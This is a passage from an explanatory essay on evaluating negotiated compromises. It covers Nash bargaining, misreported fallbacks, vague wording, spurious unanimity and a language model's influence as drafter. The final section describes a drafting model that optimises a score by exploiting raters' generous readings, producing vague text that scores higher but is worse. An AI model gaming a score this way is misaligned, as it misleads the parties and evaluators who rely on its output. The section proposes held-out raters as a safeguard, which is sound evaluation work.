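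This option matters because sometimes no acceptable compromise exists, as in the carbon-tax example when E has a 60% chance of passing if talks fail. A system that must always return a consensus statement would return one even then, while one that can report disagreement could help the parties see that they need new proposals, or payments to Z, before any vote. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn, however, that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models and that nobody should treat them as consultations with the population. If the simulated Z accepts a deal, the real Z still has to be asked.

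## Detecting misreported preferences and vague wording

Asking the real Z is also risky, because Z may lie. Suppose Z claims the fallback is worth 40 points to it instead of 30. Its reported gain falls to 2 points for B and 8 for C. The Nash product is then 2,100 for B and 3,200 for C, so the rule switches from B to C. Z's true rating rises from 42 to 48, while the total of the three parties' ratings falls from 167 to 148.

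*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) finds that under the best-known bargaining rules, a party gets more when its fallback improves and everything else stays the same. That is reasonable if the party really has a good fallback. But if the evaluator learns the fallback only from the party itself, the party can gain just as much by falsely claiming a good one.

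X can use the same trick. If it claims a fallback of 70, only A and E are good enough for it, and Z would refuse E. The table shows the results under the Nash rule when Y is honest.

| | Z reports 30 (true) | Z reports 40 |
|---|---|---|
| X reports 30 (true) | B: X gets 65, Z gets 42 | C: X gets 50, Z gets 48 |
| X reports 70 | A: X gets 90, Z gets 35 | No deal: both get 30 |

Each party gains by exaggerating if the other is honest. If both exaggerate, the talks fail, even though four of the five proposals would have helped everyone.

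Parties can also lie about how much they fear a breakdown. In the earlier tariff example, the candidate country could raise the tariff from one third to one half by pretending not to mind risk. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this kind of lie in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. When two parties' rankings of outcomes are known but their attitudes to risk are not, each does best under the Nash rule by appearing as unafraid of risk as it credibly can. If they are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares. The lie arguably makes the result fairer, since it removes the penalty for being cautious.

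Lies do more damage when the parties can also hide which outcomes they prefer. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, points out that the outcome may then be inefficient. Suppose Z tries to get C by rating B at 31 instead of 42. B's product falls to 1,050, but D wins, with 7,500 against C's 7,200. Z ends up with 40 points instead of 42, and X and Y lose 5 each. The dominance test doesn't reveal the mistake, because B no longer dominates D in the reported ratings.

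No formula removes the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. For example, B and E tie under the Borda count on the full carbon-tax list. X can make E win by ranking B last, and Z can make B win by ranking it first. Gibbard also proved a more general version that covers ratings.

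Simpler ratings don't remove the incentive to lie either. In an example from *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020), people state only which items they want, yet one of them can raise their utility under the Nash rule from 0.50 to 0.55 by lying.

An evaluator can still make lying harder. Z gains from a false fallback rating only if it is between about 38 and 48. With a lower rating B still wins, and with a higher one Z would have to refuse every proposal. Asking for fallback ratings before anyone drafts the proposals makes that range hard to guess. Evidence from outside the talks, such as farm incomes under current law or a survey of rural households, also helps.

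Calculating who could gain from a lie also helps. X would have to claim a fallback above 56.7 to move the choice from B to A. Y can't gain by exaggerating its fallback, because B is already its favourite among the proposals Z would accept. Z's claim therefore needs the most checking. If there are only two parties, the negotiation designed by Echenique and Núñez doesn't require ratings.

### Wording that each side reads its own way

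Honest parties can also give misleading ratings if they disagree about what a text means. Suppose a mediator proposes text F, "Parliament will set a fair carbon price and protect those who need help." X assumes the details will look like A, Y assumes B and Z assumes C.

| | X's rating | Y's rating | Z's rating | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, as each party reads it | 90 | 60 | 48 | 32,400 |
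| F, if the details follow A | 90 | 48 | 35 | 5,400 |
| F, if the details follow B | 65 | 60 | 42 | 12,600 |
| F, if the details follow C | 50 | 50 | 48 | 7,200 |
| F, if A, B and C are equally likely | 68.3 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 10,100 |

F dominates A, B, C and D in the ratings, but no available package can deliver what the parties expect from it. F appears to give every party its best attainable gain at once, which is a warning sign because a real compromise can rarely do so. A vague text may still be worth signing if it keeps the talks going, but the evaluator should then score it by what the parties can expect once someone fills in the details. For F, this gives a product of about 10,100, less than B's.

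Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, measured specificity separately from support. They asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. A language model used interviews with 90 people to predict how strongly each of them would support a policy. The students could revise their text and see how the predictions changed, and the policies with the most support earned a $50 bonus. Another model then scored how specific the texts were.

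| Score | What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy content | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" |
| 1 | A direction, but no figures or conditions | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2 | At least one figure or condition | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
| 3 | Several details, often linked | A rise to $18, a tax on the rich to fund it and stipends for small businesses |

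The scorer tells a 2 from a 3 by checking whether the text explains how the policy would be carried out, such as who pays, who enforces it or when it phases in. F would score 0.

Ravi and colleagues also average specificity with two other scores, for giving reasons and for acknowledging other perspectives, after rescaling all three to run from 0 to 1. This average is less useful for detecting vagueness, because a text with no policy content can get 0.67 by giving a clear reason and mentioning the other side, while a detailed plan that does neither gets 0.33. An evaluator who wants to know what the parties are agreeing to should look at specificity alone and compare only drafts on the same issue, since the minimum-wage texts in this study were much more specific than the ones on hiring.

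Some of the students could hear interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only how support was distributed. Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. The students who heard the explanations wrote texts with a higher overall score (0.46 against 0.35), mainly because they acknowledged other perspectives more often. Their texts were only slightly more specific (1.68 against 1.57), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

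The study therefore shows that texts of different quality can win the same support. It doesn't show that trying to win support makes texts vaguer, though the interviews suggest that it can. One student who hadn't heard the explanations described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning", and one who had heard them concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Both were trying to raise the support that a model predicted, so real voters might be harder to win over with vague wording.

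*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a similar risk in a real conflict. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote and rated statements online. The researchers selected those with support on all sides, and a language model combined them into polished statements for a final vote. Konya and colleagues observe that people agree more easily on abstract or inoffensive statements than on concrete ones, so scores based only on agreement may favour texts too bland to support a peace agreement.

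Ranking can separate proposals that all win high approval. In one study, five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement from every side, so agreement barely distinguished them. Participants also ranked the demands, with one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" averaged 0.88 points, and the other four averaged 0.27 to 0.33. The clear favourite was also one of the most concrete demands, so concrete wording doesn't always reduce support.

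Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer than those of human mediators, so AI-drafted statements are not necessarily vaguer than human ones. But a clear statement can still lack detail, as "Hiring should be fair to everyone" does. A direct test of vagueness would have raters score AI and human drafts on the same issue for specificity, without knowing who wrote them.

An evaluator can test whether people would still agree once details are added by writing several concrete versions of the winning text and asking the same people to rate them. If F's details followed B, X's rating would fall by 25 points and Z's by 6. An easier check is to ask each party what the text implies for a specific case, such as whether a farmer would pay more for diesel. If the answers differ by party, the text needs rewriting.

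Among the peacebuilders, for example, Israeli participants had listed any "justification" of the attack of 7 October 2023 as unacceptable. In a joint review, people worried that this would also forbid explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that a justification claims an act was morally right, while an explanation describes its causes, and that only justifications were unacceptable.

### Agreement based on opposite beliefs

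Parties may also support a precise text that they read the same way because they disagree about its effects. Suppose a package replaces emissions limits with a carbon tax and uses the revenue to cut company taxes. If the tax changes behaviour a lot, emissions fall but heavy industry shrinks. If it changes little, industry benefits from the tax cut and emissions rise without the limits. The table shows invented gains for X and Y compared with the fallback.

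| | X's gain | Y's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax changes behaviour a lot | −50 | +30 | −20 |
| The tax changes little | +20 | −40 | −20 |
| What each party expects | +13 | +23 | +36 |

X thinks there is a 10% chance that the tax will change behaviour a lot, and Y thinks there is a 90% chance. Both therefore expect to gain, and the package passes the fallback test. But if $q$ is the chance of a large change, their expected gains are

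$$g_X = 20 - 70q, \qquad g_Y = 70q - 40 .$$

X gains only if $q$ is below 0.29 and Y only if it is above 0.57, so no single value of $q$ makes the package good for both. Between the two values, both expect to lose. Their payoffs total −20 whatever happens, so even compensation afterwards couldn't leave both better off.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. He argues that unanimous preference isn't enough reason to rank one proposal above another, and that an evaluator must also consider why people prefer it. In the example, X and Y can both be rational, but the evaluator can't accept both their reasons, because X supports the package based on a prediction under which Y loses, and vice versa.

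The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a starker case, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. The problem can also affect the choice of a voting rule. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view.

One defence of the Pareto principle here is that parties are entitled to take their own risks. People trade shares because they disagree about future prices, and an evaluator who overrules both sides may know less than they do. Mongin helps answer this by distinguishing two principles. The first is that a unanimous preference should bind an outside evaluator, which Mongin rejects when the reasons behind the preference conflict. The second is that citizens have the right to decide for themselves. Mongin thinks spurious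 agreement is probably a problem for the second principle too, but not serious enough to call it into question. For a compromise, it likewise seems right that X and Y may sign the package if it affects nobody else, but that the evaluator shouldn't certify it as better for both.

Keeping the Pareto principle in these cases also creates a theoretical problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and later Mongin, proved that if people's beliefs differ, an evaluator who maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous preference has to let one person's preferences decide everything. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that respecting unanimous preferences without ignoring somebody remains difficult even if the evaluator handles beliefs more flexibly.

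Economists have therefore looked for a narrower principle. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes respecting unanimity only when people have the same tastes. That avoids the problem but would be of little use in a negotiation, where the parties by definition want different things. Mongin's broader claim, that agreement for different reasons can be spurious even without uncertainty, seems too strong because negotiating parties usually have different reasons to agree. When one party concedes on fuel rebates and another on the carbon price, they sign for different reasons, but both can be right about what they will get.

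Requiring common beliefs suits negotiations better. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* compares voting rules using a common set of beliefs, because improvements that depend on conflicting beliefs are not convincing. A shared range of probabilities is not enough if each party can judge the proposal by a different value within it. X and Y might both accept that $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, and then each use the end that suits it. The evaluator should apply the same value of $q$ to both parties and check whether both gain at every value in the range.

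To do this, the evaluator has to ask separately how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. The answers can also suggest how to repair the proposal. Y would be safer if the emissions limits returned automatically when emissions failed to fall, and X would be safer if it provided refunds when industrial output dropped. A party that refuses a clause that applies only in a case it considers unlikely may be less sure of its forecast than it claims.

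### The drafting model's influence on the agenda

Whoever writes the drafts can influence the outcome without changing anyone's ratings. The table shows what the Nash rule selects if the drafter omits some of the carbon-tax proposals.

| Left out | Winner | X's rating | Y's rating | Z's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 65 | 60 | 42 |
| B | D | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| B and D | C | 50 | 50 | 48 |
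| B, C and D | A | 90 | 48 | 35 |

A language model may do this without anyone intending it. Blair and Larson note that letting people express opinions in their own words reduces the organisers' power to fix a list of options. But some of that power passes to the model, because its instructions to write something fair don't specify which parts of people's opinions to emphasise or which trade-offs to make. A voting rule that resists exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem. Chooi and colleagues warn that similar drafts can still have a large effect on the result if voters rank them slightly differently.

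Small changes to the instructions can also affect the statements a model writes. Konya and colleagues tried prompts and examples in different languages for the Hebrew and Arabic dialogues. Native speakers compared the resulting statements without knowing how the model had produced them, and always preferred those from prompts and examples in their own language. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers also jointly checked the questions, the model's statements and the final results. In the final vote, participants judged every statement directly, and no AI helped count or interpret the votes.

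A final vote is a good check against misrepresentation, but it can't show that a better text is missing. Every winner in the table above beats the fallback for all three parties, so any of them could pass the vote. To find missing texts, the evaluator needs independent drafters, such as a second model with different instructions and a writer from each party. Everyone then rates the combined list without knowing who wrote what. If an outside draft dominates the first drafter's winner, as B dominates D, the original search was too narrow.

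### When the drafter optimises the score

Keeping the highest-scoring of many drafts overstates its quality, as the example with 16 equally good drafts showed. When the drafts differ in quality, part of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose the true quality of drafts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, and the raters' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

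$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} .$$

If the drafts' true quality and the scoring errors each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best-scoring of 100 drafts will score about 14 points above the average draft but be only about 7 points better. That is still a worthwhile improvement, so random errors alone are no reason to stop searching.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a drafter can learn to exploit them. If raters read vague promises in their own favour, a drafter that optimises the Nash product will eventually produce something like F, which scores 32,400, far above B, even though F can turn out no better than B by that measure. Further optimisation can then raise the score while making the text worse. The students who hid their meaning to win support did this by hand, but a model can try thousands of wordings.

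The winning draft should be rated again by *held-out raters*, people or models whose scores the drafter never sees during the search. The evaluator sets them aside at the start and uses their ratings once, on the finished text. If the search raised the score by 14 points with the original raters but by only 7 with the held-out raters, about half of the improvement came from fitting the text to the original raters. If the drafter sees the held-out ratings and tries again, the evaluator needs a new group of held-out raters.

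However, a second group of people might read F just as generously as the first, and a second language model may miss the same problems if it was trained similarly. So the held-out group should also answer questions that the drafter wasn't optimising for, such as what the text requires, who would pay and how likely its effects are.

The parties can also edit the winning text themselves to add a missing detail or remove a phrase that only pleased the raters. Editing can also shift influence between them, as the critiques did in the Habermas Machine experiments, so everyone should rate the edited text against the original. If the edited text dominates the original, the evaluator can adopt it. If it helps some parties and hurts others, the group has to choose between the two versions, and the evaluator should show who gains and who loses.
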